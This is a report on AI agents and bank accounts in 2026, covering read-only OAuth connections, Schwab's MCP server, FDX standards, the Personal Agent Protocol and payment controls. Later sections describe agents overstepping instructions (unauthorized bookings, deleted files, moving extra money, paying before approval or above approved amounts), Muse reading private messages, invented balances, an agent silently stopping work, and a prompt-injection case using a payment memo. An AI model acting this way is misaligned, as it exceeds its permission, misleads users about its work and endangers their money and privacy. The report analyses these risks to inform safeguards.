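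The loyalty problem weakens the case for agents but does little to support the October blocks. A read-only connection already shows an agent's maker a customer's balances and debts, which is most of what it would need to steer her towards an expensive loan. The banks' own assistants have divided loyalties too, since a bank has little reason to recommend a competitor. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* warns bank executives that the agent "does not work for the consumer", but the danger it describes is that banks will lose control of the customer relationship and the accompanying data.

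A bank worried about agents' loyalty could set conditions for access, such as requiring developers to disclose referral payments before their agents recommend a loan. The conditions that banks announced in October instead covered log-ins, human approval and liability.

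## Approved access to read account data

JPMorgan blocks AI agents that try to log in with a customer's password, but the same agents may be able to read the customer's balance through an open banking provider. The finance features of Muse, the agent Meta launched on 8 September 2026, work this way. They use account connections from Plaid, which announced the arrangement in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026).

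### Connecting Muse to a bank

Many such connections follow a common standard called OAuth. At a bank that uses it, a customer who wants Muse to see her checking account goes through roughly these steps:

1. She asks Muse to connect an account. A Plaid window opens, and she picks her bank from a list.
2. Plaid sends her to the bank's own website or app, along with a request that identifies Plaid and states what data it wants.
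3. She signs in there. If the bank texts her a security code, she types it into the bank's page.
4. The bank shows her what she is about to share and asks which accounts to include. She ticks her checking account and leaves out her savings.
5. The bank sends her back to Plaid with a one-time code. Plaid proves its own identity to the bank and exchanges the code for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code could not use it alone.
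6. Plaid gives Meta a separate token for this customer's connection.
7. She asks Muse whether she can afford a $600 flight. Muse uses Meta's token to request her balance from Plaid, which obtains it from the bank.
8. Months later she changes her mind and disconnects Muse in Plaid Portal, where customers manage their Plaid connections. Muse's next request fails.

The bank's token stays with Plaid, so the agent's maker holds only a Plaid access token. Replit, whose AI agent builds apps, says in its documentation, for example, that it stores a Plaid access token for each person's connection and uses it when the agent or an app requests data. This arrangement lets Plaid cut off a misbehaving app at every bank at once, but it also means the customer's data passes through one more company.

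Credential sharing differs at almost every point:

| | Credential sharing | Read-only connection through OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the password | The agent or its maker, as well as the bank | The bank alone |
| What the software can do | Try anything the customer can do online | Read the accounts and types of data she chose |
| What the bank sees | A log-in that resembles the customer's own | A request from a company it recognizes |
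| What a thief gains by stealing the key | Possible control of the account | At most, the data the token covers |
| How the customer stops it | She changes her password, which also cuts off other services that use it | She revokes one connection |

Credential sharing is clumsy to undo. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that in November 2025 Schwab made some clients who had given their log-ins to outside data vendors reset their credentials. If the vendors had used access tokens instead, Schwab could have cut off a vendor without making clients reset anything.

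More than half of data-sharing connections in North America now use token-based APIs, according to the Financial Data Exchange's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026). The Exchange, known as FDX, is the industry body that writes the technical standard for many of these connections. Many other connections may still depend on passwords. McGuirk says Plaid reaches more than 12,000 US financial institutions and apps but doesn't say how many of them issue tokens. A customer of a small credit union may still have to type her password into Plaid's window.

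### What Muse receives

McGuirk lists the data that Muse can receive, from balances to mortgage information, and ends the list with "and more". The four Plaid products she names (Transactions, Investments, Liabilities and Balance) all supply information, though her promise that people can "take action" through conversations with Muse could suggest that Plaid lets Muse pay bills.

Computer, a general-purpose agent from the AI search company Perplexity, had such a link before Muse did. Plaid (2026) announced it in April. OpenAI followed on 15 May with a preview for ChatGPT's Pro subscribers in the United States. Robinson (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about personal finance. Few of them will have connected an account, since most people don't pay for the Pro plan. Schwab, meanwhile,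 catches only dozens of password log-ins a week. Most of what people currently want from an agent may not require it to enter their accounts.

### Schwab's own server

Schwab's planned connection also keeps the client's password away from the AI model, but it gives the broker much more say over what the model can do.

An MCP server is a program that offers an AI model a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of inputs. One might return an account balance, and another might search for research on a company. The model picks a tool and sends a request, and the server checks it, carries it out and returns the result. If the list contains no tool for transfers, the model cannot send $50 to the electric company through that server, however the instruction is worded.

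Plaid lets agent makers reach thousands of institutions through a single connection, so Meta can use the same one for a customer's checking account at one bank and her mortgage at another. Schwab would instead run its own MCP server and decide which data a model may read and which tools it may call. On 28 October Wurster told financial advisers that an MCP server gave the broker "control over that entire experience", Cohen reported.

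MCP alone doesn't give a broker this control, because others can build a server on top of an existing API. Truthifi's *Schwab MCP Server* describes programs that sit between Claude and Schwab's API, including some that clients host themselves. An aggregator could also offer its data through an MCP server. Control depends on who runs the server, because the operator writes the list of tools.

It is not yet clear whether Schwab's server will be read-only. Wurster has ruled out transfers but also said that clients were trading "through LLMs and APIs". In the remarks Cohen quotes, Wurster did not say whether any of those trades went through the new server. The server was still in its one-model trial when EconoTimes reported on it on 21 October.

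Schwab's design better protects clients against an agent that exceeds its instructions, because Schwab can remove a risky tool for every model at once. It is less convenient for someone with accounts at five institutions if each approves different models and offers different tools. Sean Estrada, who works on standards at the payments company Stripe, warned at an FDX webinar in July that consumers could have a worse experience if every institution kept its own registry of trusted agents.

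A broker that writes the list of tools can also leave out information that might lead clients to move their money. For example, it might supply a client's cash balance but not the interest rate on it. Nothing suggests that Schwab plans to do this. An aggregator has less reason to withhold such information because it has to satisfy customers at thousands of apps.

### The standard behind the connections

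Without a common standard, an app would need different code for every bank, and one bank's "balance" might include pending payments while another's did not. FDX, a non-profit founded in 2018 that works in the United States and Canada, tries to prevent this with a standard for how apps request data, how customers consent and what form the data takes. Customers' data does not pass through FDX itself. FDX (2026) counts about 200 member organizations and more than 114 million customer accounts connected through APIs that follow its standard.

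Canada chose FDX in November as the technical standards body for its open banking system, as Sandle (2026) reported in *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority*. This is useful to customers of the Canadian banks that blocked agents in October, because those banks now have a common design for approved access. But the banks still have to build it, and write access will come later.

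FDX began studying agents in earnest this year. In April it published a brief that distinguished three things an agent might do:

- collect data through an API with credentials that the bank has issued to a company
- manage a customer's permissions for her, for instance by renewing them when they expire
- log in with the customer's own password

FDX then asked the industry for comments. It received 30 submissions totaling more than 500 pages and presented the main themes on 16 July, at a webinar whose speakers included JPMorgan's head of product for open banking. On one slide, FDX summed up the responses by writing that companies "converge on the problems" and "diverge on the solutions".

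The steps described above rely on a person reading the bank's consent page, which is a weakness when an AI agent fills the second role on FDX's list. In FDX's example, a consumer asks an assistant to connect her bank account to an app and "keep it connected". When the permission expires a year later, the assistant renews it without asking her. Six months after that, the app requests access to her investments, and the assistant approves that too because it seems to fit her goals. The bank's records would show valid consent each time, although she made only the first decision.

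Asking the customer for approval every time would bring back the problem of requests that nobody reads. FDX mentions time limits and extra checks for risky actions as possible solutions. For example, a bank could let an assistant renew an existing permission but require the customer herself to approve access to any new kind of data.

Agents also make it harder to decide in advance what data an app needs. A budgeting app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can ask only for checking account transactions. An assistant might help with a budget today and compare mortgages tomorrow. It can request everything at the start, which gives it data it may never use, or it can ask the customer for access each time it needs more data. FDX warns that agents may go back to using passwords if the approved route becomes too cumbersome.

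In July, FDX described this as a choice between the "front door" of approved access and screen-scraping using customers' passwords. It said the approved route should work better for both developers and customers. Some major AI companies already help by making their models refuse to log in to a bank with a customer's credentials. But people can still use open-source tools to log in this way, and banks told FDX that this traffic was growing and harder to detect than older forms of scraping.

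Companies disagree most clearly about whether an agent needs its own identity. Some told FDX that a new signal would help a bank trace which agent had acted and who operated it. Others thought existing contracts and registration were enough, because the company that holds the API credentials is responsible for whatever software it uses. The second view seems reasonable for reading balances. If Meta's software requests too much data, the bank or Plaid can raise that with Meta, whether an AI model or an ordinary script made the request. The case for a separate signal is stronger when a bank needs to know whether the customer or her agent made a decision.

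As of July, none of this had produced a finished standard for agents. FDX promised a paper summarizing the responses, planned more work by its AI task force in the autumn, and raised the possibility of an "agent-safe" version of its API rules. It had deliberately left liability out of the April brief.

### Limits of read-only access

A token protects the password and prevents the agent from moving money, but the data it gives access to can still be very sensitive. A year of transactions may show that a customer sees a therapist, donates to a mosque, pays union dues or has started missing rent payments. If the data also covers her mortgage and investments, Muse's maker could know more about her finances than any one of her banks.

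FDX points out that revoking the token stops new data from flowing but leaves the app with what it has already received. This was true of older apps too, and customers often expect it, since someone who disconnects a payment app may still want it to remember her account number. With agents, it is harder to say what deletion would mean. An agent might have turned six months of a customer's transactions into notes about her spending habits, which it consults whenever she asks a question. Its maker could delete the transactions and still leave the notes.

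The data may also reach more companies than the customer realizes. Suppose a small budgeting company collects her transactions and sends them to another company's AI model for sorting. The bank may have no agreement with the model's maker and may not know the maker is involved. FDX describes a better design in which the budgeting company asks the model how to classify a merchant code without sharing the customer's transactions. A bank that sees only a valid request from the budgeting company can't easily tell which design the company uses.

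Prompt injection also remains possible. A stranger could send the customer $1 with instructions hidden in the payment message, which her agent might later read in her list of transactions. The read-only connection would prevent the agent from moving her money, but if the agent can also send email, the instructions might get it to forward her balances to someone.

Read-only access limits what an agent can do through one connection, but the agent can have others. Muse can't pay an electricity bill through Plaid, but it can shop through Link, a digital wallet from Stripe. At businesses that don't accept Link, the wallet gives Muse a single-use virtual card for the purchase the customer has approved. If a customer connects both Plaid and Link, Muse can read her bank account and spend her money, but through separate channels with separate permissions.

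An agent that can only read account data can still influence where money goes. Say a customer keeps $20,000 in an account that pays almost no interest. Muse tells her that another bank pays 3.5%, or about $700 a year. She opens the new account and moves the money herself in ten minutes from her phone, so her old bank has no agent to block. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* noted in May that the launch could affect banks' relationships with their customers.

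Bad advice can affect the account in the same way. If the agent recommends an unsuitable investment or mistakes a fraudulent invoice for a real one, the customer may make the payment herself. Her bank would see her usual device and a correct password, and would have little evidence that an agent was involved.

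## Approved access to move money

A customer whose agent has a read-only connection must still pay her own bills. None of the four large US institutions lets an outside agent pay them for her, and the two sides disagree most about this.

Suppose a customer's electricity bill is $200, it is due on Friday, and she wants her agent to pay it. Even an honest agent that she chose herself could go wrong in several ways:

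- It misreads the bill and pays $2,000, or finds an old bill and pays $240.
- It believes a fake invoice in her email and sends $200 to a fraudster.
- The bank is slow to confirm the payment, so the agent assumes it failed and pays again.

A design for approved payments has to prevent these mistakes or keep them small. It also has to be less trouble than paying the bill by hand.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

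Sierra and Meta are leading the Personal Agent Protocol standard, or Poppy. Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder, *Bret Taylor*, dates the announcement to 6 October 2026, a week before Dimon's remarks. A draft followed on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November.

The Personal Agent Protocol website calls the present situation "all or nothing". A company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the customer, able to do everything the customer can. The protocol adds levels of access in between. In the website's hotel example, any agent can search for rooms, but it can see a guest's reservations only after she signs in, and it needs her approval to book.

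If the customer's bank adopted the protocol, her agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. The agent looks for a file called poppy.json, which every participating company keeps at a standard address on its own website. The file names the bank, lists the permissions an agent can request and gives the routes it can use.
2. As a guest, the agent can do whatever the bank allows without a sign-in, such as finding out how long a bill payment takes.
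3. To go further, it sends her to the bank's own sign-in page. This is the OAuth process that many read-only connections use, so the agent never sees her password.
4. She chooses whether the agent may only view her account or also make changes.
5. The agent works through whichever route the bank offers: an API, the bank's web pages, or a conversation with the bank's own AI agent.
6. The access lasts until she or the bank revokes it.

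The web page route differs from a password log-in, even though the agent may visit the same pages, because the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to and the bank enforces the permissions the customer granted on every page. An agent with permission only to view could open the transfer page but not send money. The bank has to build those checks, however, and one with hundreds of old pages may prefer to offer only an API.

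Under the protocol, a company can let agents sign in with the customer's email and password, and can grant less access to agents that do. The banks that object to password log-ins could leave the option off.

The first draft let customers choose only between read-only and write access, which poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, described in October as "the whole menu for now". A customer who wanted one bill paid would have had to grant the same access as a customer who wanted her savings moved.

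According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language guide, version 1.0 allows finer distinctions between permissions. The guide's sample file, for an imaginary shop, has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and editing addresses, and marks whether an agent's changes can be undone. A bank could use the same format to separate permission to pay companies the customer has paid before from permission to add a new payee.

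The core standard still doesn't cover payments. According to the website, companies or industries can add them later through extensions. Park reports that version 1.0 came with a shopping extension that Shopify helped write, but that signed approvals, payments tied to them, and push notifications were still on the roadmap. Push notifications could alert a customer that her agent was waiting for an answer. The banks could not have solved their October problem by adopting the draft, because it lacked the parts that matter most for paying a bill.

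A bank could also adopt Poppy without changing its policy. Citi, for example, could publish a file that offers agents permission only to view accounts. The protocol gives a bank a clear way to tell agents what they may do, but the bank still has to decide whether agents may make payments.

None of the partners named in poppy.md or by Park is a bank that blocked agents in October. The launch partners included Stripe, Walmart and the mortgage company Rocket. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard joined three days later. By mid-November there were more than 100 partners. Most of them aren't named in either source, so they could include one of the banks that blocked agents.

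### Proving what the customer approved

In November, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had asked her agent to do. This is difficult because a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

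A customer might tell her agent to pay "the usual electricity bill, about $200", and her bank might then receive a request for $2,000. The agent's maker may have a record of the conversation, but the bank has only the request.

Muse already requests the customer's approval before it spends money, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That is a sensible precaution, but the customer responds to Meta's software. If the agent has accepted false details from a fake invoice, its request may repeat them.

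A signed approval would give the bank its own evidence. For example, the customer's phone could hold a secret key. The bank shows her the payee and the amount, and she confirms with her fingerprint. The phone then uses the key to calculate a signature from those exact details. If the agent changes $200 to $2,000 afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the bank rejects the payment.

Developers outside Sierra and Meta have already built something similar. Three days after the draft appeared, the software company Datalayer released a kit for building agents and company systems that follow it. Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes an extension called Operations, which works like this:

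1. The company proposes an action in full, such as a payment of $200 to the electric company.
2. The customer approves that exact version. If anything in it changes, she has to approve it again.
3. The agent confirms the action, and the company carries it out at most once.

The last step lets an agent that never heard back safely resend its confirmation, because the bank will recognize the operation and won't pay twice. This protection doesn't help if the agent forgets what it did on Monday and starts a new operation on Tuesday.

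The extension also offers standing permissions that the customer approves once, with a limit on each term. In one of the kit's examples, software pays invoices at a bank. Charles lists Operations separately from the official draft, so Operations is evidence that developers can build such approvals, but not that Sierra and Meta have settled on this design.

Signed approvals would also help with part of the work Bank of America is doing with agent developers to trace money. The bank could show that the customer had approved a transfer to an online bank. If her agent later moved the money again, she would still need the online bank to keep a similar record and link it to the first.

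### Which controls stop which mistakes

A bank can also limit an agent in other ways, some of which don't depend on the customer reading anything. The table applies them to the $200 bill, on the assumption that the bank enforces each control itself, because an agent that misreads a bill could also misread its own spending limit.

| Control | Pays $2,000 instead of $200 | Pays a fraudster $200 | Pays $200 twice |
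|---|---|---|---|
| Customer approves every payment | Stops it if she reads the amount | Stops it if she notices the wrong payee | Stops it if she remembers the earlier payment |
| Cap of $250 per payment | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Cap of $250 per month | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Stops the second payment |
| List of approved payees | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
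| Separate account holding $300 | Stops it | Doesn't stop it, but limits the total loss to $300 | Stops the second payment |
| One-day delay with an alert | Stops it if she or the bank notices in time | Stops it if she or the bank notices in time | Stops it if she or the bank notices in time |
| Proof of the agent's identity | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

Approval of every payment depends on the customer's attention, even though it looks like the most complete protection. She will probably notice $2,000 but may not notice $240 if she doesn't remember the bill, and a fraudster can call his account "City Electric Billing". The duplicate may be hardest to spot because every detail of the request is correct, but she has already paid. The bank could help by adding to the approval screen: "You paid this company $200 on Monday."

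Spending caps work even while the customer is asleep. A cap on each payment is weak by itself, since a fraudster who tricks the agent could have it make ten payments of $200. A monthly cap limits the total, but if a hot August pushes a utility bill to $270 and over the cap, the payment will fail unless the customer raises the limit or approves the payment herself.

A list of approved payees prevents payment of a fake invoice, as long as the agent can't add names to the list. Fraudsters would then try to change the list, perhaps with a message that the electric company has a new bank account. A bank should therefore make the customer confirm any new payee or changed account number herself, even if it lets her agent pay existing payees freely.

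The separate account is the only one of these controls that a customer can set up without waiting for her main bank. It works only if the agent can't reach her other money. If both accounts share a log-in and the agent has the password, it can get around the $300 limit. An overdraft or an automatic top-up from her savings would also let it spend more than $300.

A delay gives the bank time to notice problems that individual customers can't. If an update causes an agent to pay thousands of customers' electricity bills twice overnight, each customer sees one odd payment, but the bank can see the pattern and cancel the duplicates. The drawback is that the agent has to start earlier, and if a customer asks it on Friday to pay a bill due that day, the payment will be late. A delay makes more sense for a large payment or a new payee than for $200 to a company the customer has paid for years.

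The best arrangement for this bill is probably a combination in which the customer gives her agent standing permission to pay only the electric company, up to $250 a month. The $2,000 payment, the payment to the fraudster and the second $200 payment would all fail. The agent could still pay $240 by mistake, but the extra $40 would go to the electric company, which would normally credit it to her next bill. In a month when she owed only $120, a duplicate payment would fall within the cap, and the company would normally credit that too.

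A standing permission would help a customer who ignores reminders more than having to approve every payment would, and it might well be safer, because it doesn't rely on her noticing anything. It resembles an automatic payment with a limit, except that the agent can choose the day and wait for her wages to arrive. It might also satisfy Bank of America, if the bank accepted her approval of the standing permission as the human approval it requires.

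The same limits would not suit every task. An agent that looks for better savings rates needs to move thousands of dollars, sometimes to a bank the customer has never used. A monthly cap of $250 would make it useless, and a cap of $20,000 would offer little protection. Requiring the customer's approval and a delay makes more sense, particularly since waiting a day to move $20,000 would lose only about $2 in interest at 3.5%.

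### Proof of the agent's identity

Proof of identity does not prevent any of the mistakes in the table, because the customer's real agent makes them, but banks want it for other reasons. In the American Banker opinion piece *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argues that banks urgently need rules for verifying agents. KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks banks make on people who open accounts.

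Most such schemes rely on digital signatures. The agent's maker holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. Someone who builds a fake Muse can copy how the real one describes itself, but can't produce its signature without the secret key.

Visa and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), it lets a business verify an agent on each request, while Poppy covers which customer sent the agent and whether the agent may change anything, so a business might need both. On the same day that Poppy launched, Instinct and Decagon, a maker of customer service agents, launched a competing scheme called the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT). It covers both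 the agent's identity and the customer's permission. PACT has since become an input to Poppy's working group.

If a thief gave a stolen password to his own copy of an agent, its requests would still carry a genuine signature. The bank therefore needs both proof of the agent's identity and evidence that the customer herself authorized it, such as a sign-in on the bank's page.

A bank's fraud checks would still be more useful if agents identified themselves. In the earlier made-up example, log-ins by customers' agents lowered the chance that a suspicious log-in was a theft from 1 in 11 to 1 in 111. If those agents identified themselves and used an approved route, the bank could apply its old checks to only the remaining log-ins, and the chance would return to 1 in 11. This works only if honest agents gain something by identifying themselves.

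Singapore's central bank wants banks to make a broader check, verifying an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money, as PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reported in August. For the electricity bill, the bank would confirm that the agent was genuine, that the customer had let it pay that company, and that $200 was within the limit. The misread bill would pass the first two checks but fail the third.

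### Where agents can already act

Some financial companies already let agents do more than read account data. They mostly limit what the agent can do or require a person's approval, which suggests they share some of the large banks' worries.

The German bank Scalable Capital requires the customer to approve each trade and bans the agent from making withdrawals. The approval step guards against an order for 500 shares when the customer wanted 50, and the ban keeps a fraudster from emptying the account. Neither rule protects a customer who approves a bad investment on the agent's advice. The ban also means the agent can't pay the customer's electricity bill.

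Mercury, which offers banking to businesses and individuals, is one of the first companies to use Poppy. Park reports that Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, review transactions, sort receipts, and request payments and transfers. Mercury sends the money only after the request has gone through the account's approval policy.

How much that protects a customer depends on her policy. If a company required its finance director to approve anything above $1,000, the $200 electricity bill would go through without her review, but she would see the mistaken $2,000 payment before it went through. Someone with a personal account would have to approve payments herself or rely on fixed limits.

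On 17 November, Mercury's published Poppy file still followed version 0.4, as did the files of three Shopify stores that Park checked. Version 0.4 is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for the new version could not use any of these files. The mismatch may not last long, but it shows how new the protocol is. Sierra's announcement also listed Synchrony, which issues store credit cards, among the companies using Poppy, but Park points out that Synchrony was only exploring how agents might help people find products and financing.

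Cards are another way to limit an agent. In August, Mercury introduced cards for AI agents, along with budget controls and expense rules (Bacudo, 2026, *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards*). The cards are for business customers, who can give an agent its own card and budget, somewhat as they would a new employee, instead of the password to the main account. If the agent misbehaves, the company can cancel that card without affecting anyone else's.

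Yang described in November how smaller banks were giving agents access to accounts while JPMorgan and others restricted it. Her article covers Lead Bank and Cross River Bank, which provide the regulated accounts behind many other companies' apps, and Increase, which offers banking services through an API. Such banks already deal mostly with software, so they may find it easier than JPMorgan does to accept payment instructions from agents.

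Their example only slightly weakens the claim that no bank can safely admit agents. A business that connects its own payment software knows what the software is for and often has staff to check the results. JPMorgan has millions of ordinary customers, many of whom would connect an agent quickly and never look at its settings. The companies' example would be more persuasive if they published how many payments agents had made and how many had gone wrong.

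### Who gains from writing the rules

Approved access requires a standard and a way to decide which agents a bank should trust. Critics worry that whoever writes the standard or chooses the agents will gain power over competitors.

They have some reason to worry about Poppy. Meta co-leads the standard and makes Muse, which competes with other agents that may have to follow the standard. Sierra sells customer service agents, and one of the protocol's routes is a conversation with a company's own agent. Bret Taylor, Sierra's co-founder, sits on the board of OpenAI, which joined as a design partner in October.

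Neely, a consultant in Sydney, expects companies to make money from the roles around the standard. He writes that a protocol can be "free to adopt and still be expensive to rely on". The roles that matter, he says, are running discovery, setting the default permissions, seeing the sessions and carrying the liability. A company that sees sessions at many businesses would learn patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them for advertising or to charge people different prices. Meta could be in that position if Muse deals with a customer's bank, airline and electric company.

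Poppy's design partly addresses his point about discovery. Each company publishes the file on its own website, so there is no central directory from which Meta could remove a bank it disliked. But Meta still decides what Muse does with the file. Muse now looks for Poppy first on every site it visits, according to Sierra, which pressures businesses to adopt Poppy even if they prefer another standard.

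Supporters can also point to the license, which lets anyone use the protocol for free. Datalayer, an outside company, had a working kit within three days, which suggests that the protocol is open in practice. A small developer can therefore build an agent that follows the rules, but the license doesn't require any bank to give that agent access.

Competition between standards may limit the power of any one sponsor. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS doubts that a single protocol will win. Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026) notes that Stripe and Shopify were already using Visa's rival protocol when they joined Poppy. Visa itself joined three days later. Large companies can evidently support several standards and see which survives. That is much harder for a credit union with four programmers, which may have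 to pick one and hope its members' agents use it.

Another reply is that companies are writing these standards together. In slides about the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that Google backs, Handa (2026) writes that "Co-development matters more than ownership" and names ten companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Joint development gives some protection against Google, but less to a start-up that competes with all of them.

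Banks may turn out to be the more important gatekeepers. Under Poppy, each company decides which agents to allow, so a bank could adopt the standard and then admit only its commercial partners, or charge the others. There is a precedent in read-only access, where JPMorgan reached agreements in November 2025 to charge financial technology companies for customers' data, according to PYMNTS's *Data access news and trends*. Two months earlier, Stripe had told the federal consumer regulator that banks should not "unlawfully charge access fees" for connecting accounts. Meta could probably afford a similar fee for payments, but a small competitor might not be able to.

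Neely suggests that executives ask whether an uncertified agent can still reach their business. Such an agent should be able to look up a shop's opening hours, but a bank has good reason to insist on some vetting before an agent makes a payment from someone's account. The fairest method would be a published test that the bank's own assistant also has to pass. Poppy would make favoritism somewhat easier to spot, because a bank's file is public and anyone could compare the permissions it offers outside agents with what it lets its own assistant do.

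## How much harm agents do inside accounts, and whether approved access reduces it

As of early December 2026, no US bank appears to have published a case in which an outside AI agent lost a customer money. Banks may know of losses they haven't disclosed. The public evidence consists of one news report based on unnamed sources, some complaints about AI agents (mostly from Meta employees about Muse), and laboratory tests that involved no real bank accounts. It shows fairly well what mistakes agents make, but not how much those mistakes have cost bank customers.

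### What the banks' sources reported

Most claims that agents are loose in US bank accounts go back to the Axios article that Mills published on 22 October. The unnamed sources described three things:

- Outside agents were operating in customers' accounts, generally because the customer had given them permission and a password.
- Some agents had contacted banks' call centers.
- Some agents had attempted actions that appeared to be independent of the customer's instructions.

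The last claim is the most worrying and also the vaguest, because the same sources said many banks couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. An agent that seemed to act independently could have been following an old instruction or misunderstanding a recent one.

Mills doesn't say what the agents attempted, whether they succeeded or whether anyone lost money. Bank executives called the situation "horrifying", but the concern one official described was about potential harm to customers' finances. Banks were also planning how to restore customers' access after a serious incident, which doesn't show that one has happened. The calls may have been harmless, though they show that an agent blocked on a bank's website can still try calling.

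EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report. It also notes that Axios named four banks as responding to the risk but did not say that each had confirmed an incident. CBS News ran the story a day later, but it relied on Axios and an interview with Mills, so it doesn't independently confirm the report.

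Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. This is compatible with Mills's account, because Mills didn't say which banks had found what. Either the problem had not reached every bank or some banks couldn't detect it.

There is good evidence that customers send agents to log in to their accounts, since Schwab says publicly that it blocks such log-ins every week. The evidence that some agents act on their own is much weaker. It comes from unnamed people at banks that often couldn't tell what the customer had asked for.

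Losses caused by agents would also be hard to spot in the existing figures. Pape, citing the Federal Trade Commission, noted that US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. If agents' mistakes had caused $10 million in losses, they would account for less than 0.1% of that total. Customers might not realize that an agent had caused a loss, and those who had broken their bank's rules by sharing a password might prefer not to mention the agent.

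### Four kinds of failure

Harm from an agent can mean several different things. An agent that a customer asks to pay her $200 electricity bill could fail in four ways:

- **It misreads the instruction.** It finds an old bill and pays $240.
- **It exceeds the instruction.** It pays the $200, decides that her checking account looks low and moves $1,000 out of her savings.
- **It falls for prompt injection.** Text planted in an email gets it to send money to a stranger.
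- **It works for a thief.** Someone who has stolen her password gives it to his own agent, which does exactly what he asks.

A more capable agent should misread fewer bills, but it would also serve a thief better.

It can be hard to tell from outside which failure has occurred. In September, Muse negotiated the sale of an item on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup, but the seller didn't realize anyone was coming. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. If the seller had approved the arrangement earlier without realizing it, asking him for permission would not have prevented the problem.

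### Complaints about Muse

The most detailed reports of a consumer agent misbehaving come from inside Meta. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, described more than two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done that employees didn't want.

One employee used Muse for fishing weather and tides. Earlier in November, Muse added "two bank updates" to a message to him: a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to someone else or Muse had made them up. Meta said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations (false information that an AI model invents) and that it had already dealt with them.

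A leak would be worse for the account's owner, but an invented balance could also do harm. An agent acting on a false balance of $5,900 might schedule a payment that overdraws the customer's account.

Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she hadn't knowingly let it read. Reuters reproduced this with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. On an Android phone, Muse read the message through a general permission to see notifications, which it had obtained during setup. This evidence is stronger than the other complaints because outsiders repeated the result. Many banks send balance alerts as notifications, so an agent with this permission might see account information without connecting to the bank.

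Agents have also reportedly done things nobody requested. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) covered the same internal posts. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) noted that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had described a different agent, OpenClaw, deleting her files after she gave it access to her email.

None of these incidents took place inside a bank account, and they don't show how often Muse fails. People had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, and Meta called the cases "isolated incidents". *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news item, reports that Meta also told the news site TechCrunch that employees test different versions of Muse from the public one. But the posts include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

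Meta has safeguards. When Muse launched, Paul reported that a separate agent monitors its planned actions and in certain cases makes it ask for authorization. This monitoring does little to help when an agent stops working without telling the user. One employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors, without telling the employee. A customer who relies on such an agent to pay her bills may not learn that it failed until she is charged a late fee.

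### How agents perform in tests

Controlled tests in 2026 of how often agents fail mostly suggest that they handle simple errands well, are much less reliable at complicated financial work, and pay too readily when a website asks for money.

In *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to tell AI agents from people, every browsing agent completed all three tasks. The agents booked a flight, shopped online and used a community forum, typically within three minutes, on pages the researchers had built. Paying a familiar electricity bill is probably closer to these tasks than to the work in the next test.

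*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 jobs of the kind bank employees do, such as reconciling returned payments or settling a loan. Each model tried each job eight times, making 1,600 attempts in all. When the whole job came in one instruction, the models did everything correctly in 34% to 55% of attempts. When a simulated colleague supplied information and changed instructions along the way, they succeeded in about 37% to 44%.

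Not every failure in those figures cost a customer money, because an attempt could fail over a badly updated record. But some errors did. In one job, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees, and they did so in 27 of 32 attempts. In most of those, the customer ended up $344.20 short. The models had already subtracted the fees from the refund, then collected them again as a separate step.

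Rupawalla also audited nine jobs in which the agent needed approval before it could move money. In 41 of the 255 attempts that reached a payment, the payment didn't match an approval. The agents paid before getting approval in 31 cases and paid the wrong amount in the other 10. Gemini 4 Argon once transferred $51,800 after reading that a request was still pending, when it had permission for only $43,650. Grok 4.7 made no such error in 67 attempts, so these errors aren't inevitable. But Grok did worse than the other models on much of the remaining work.

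#### Agents on scam websites

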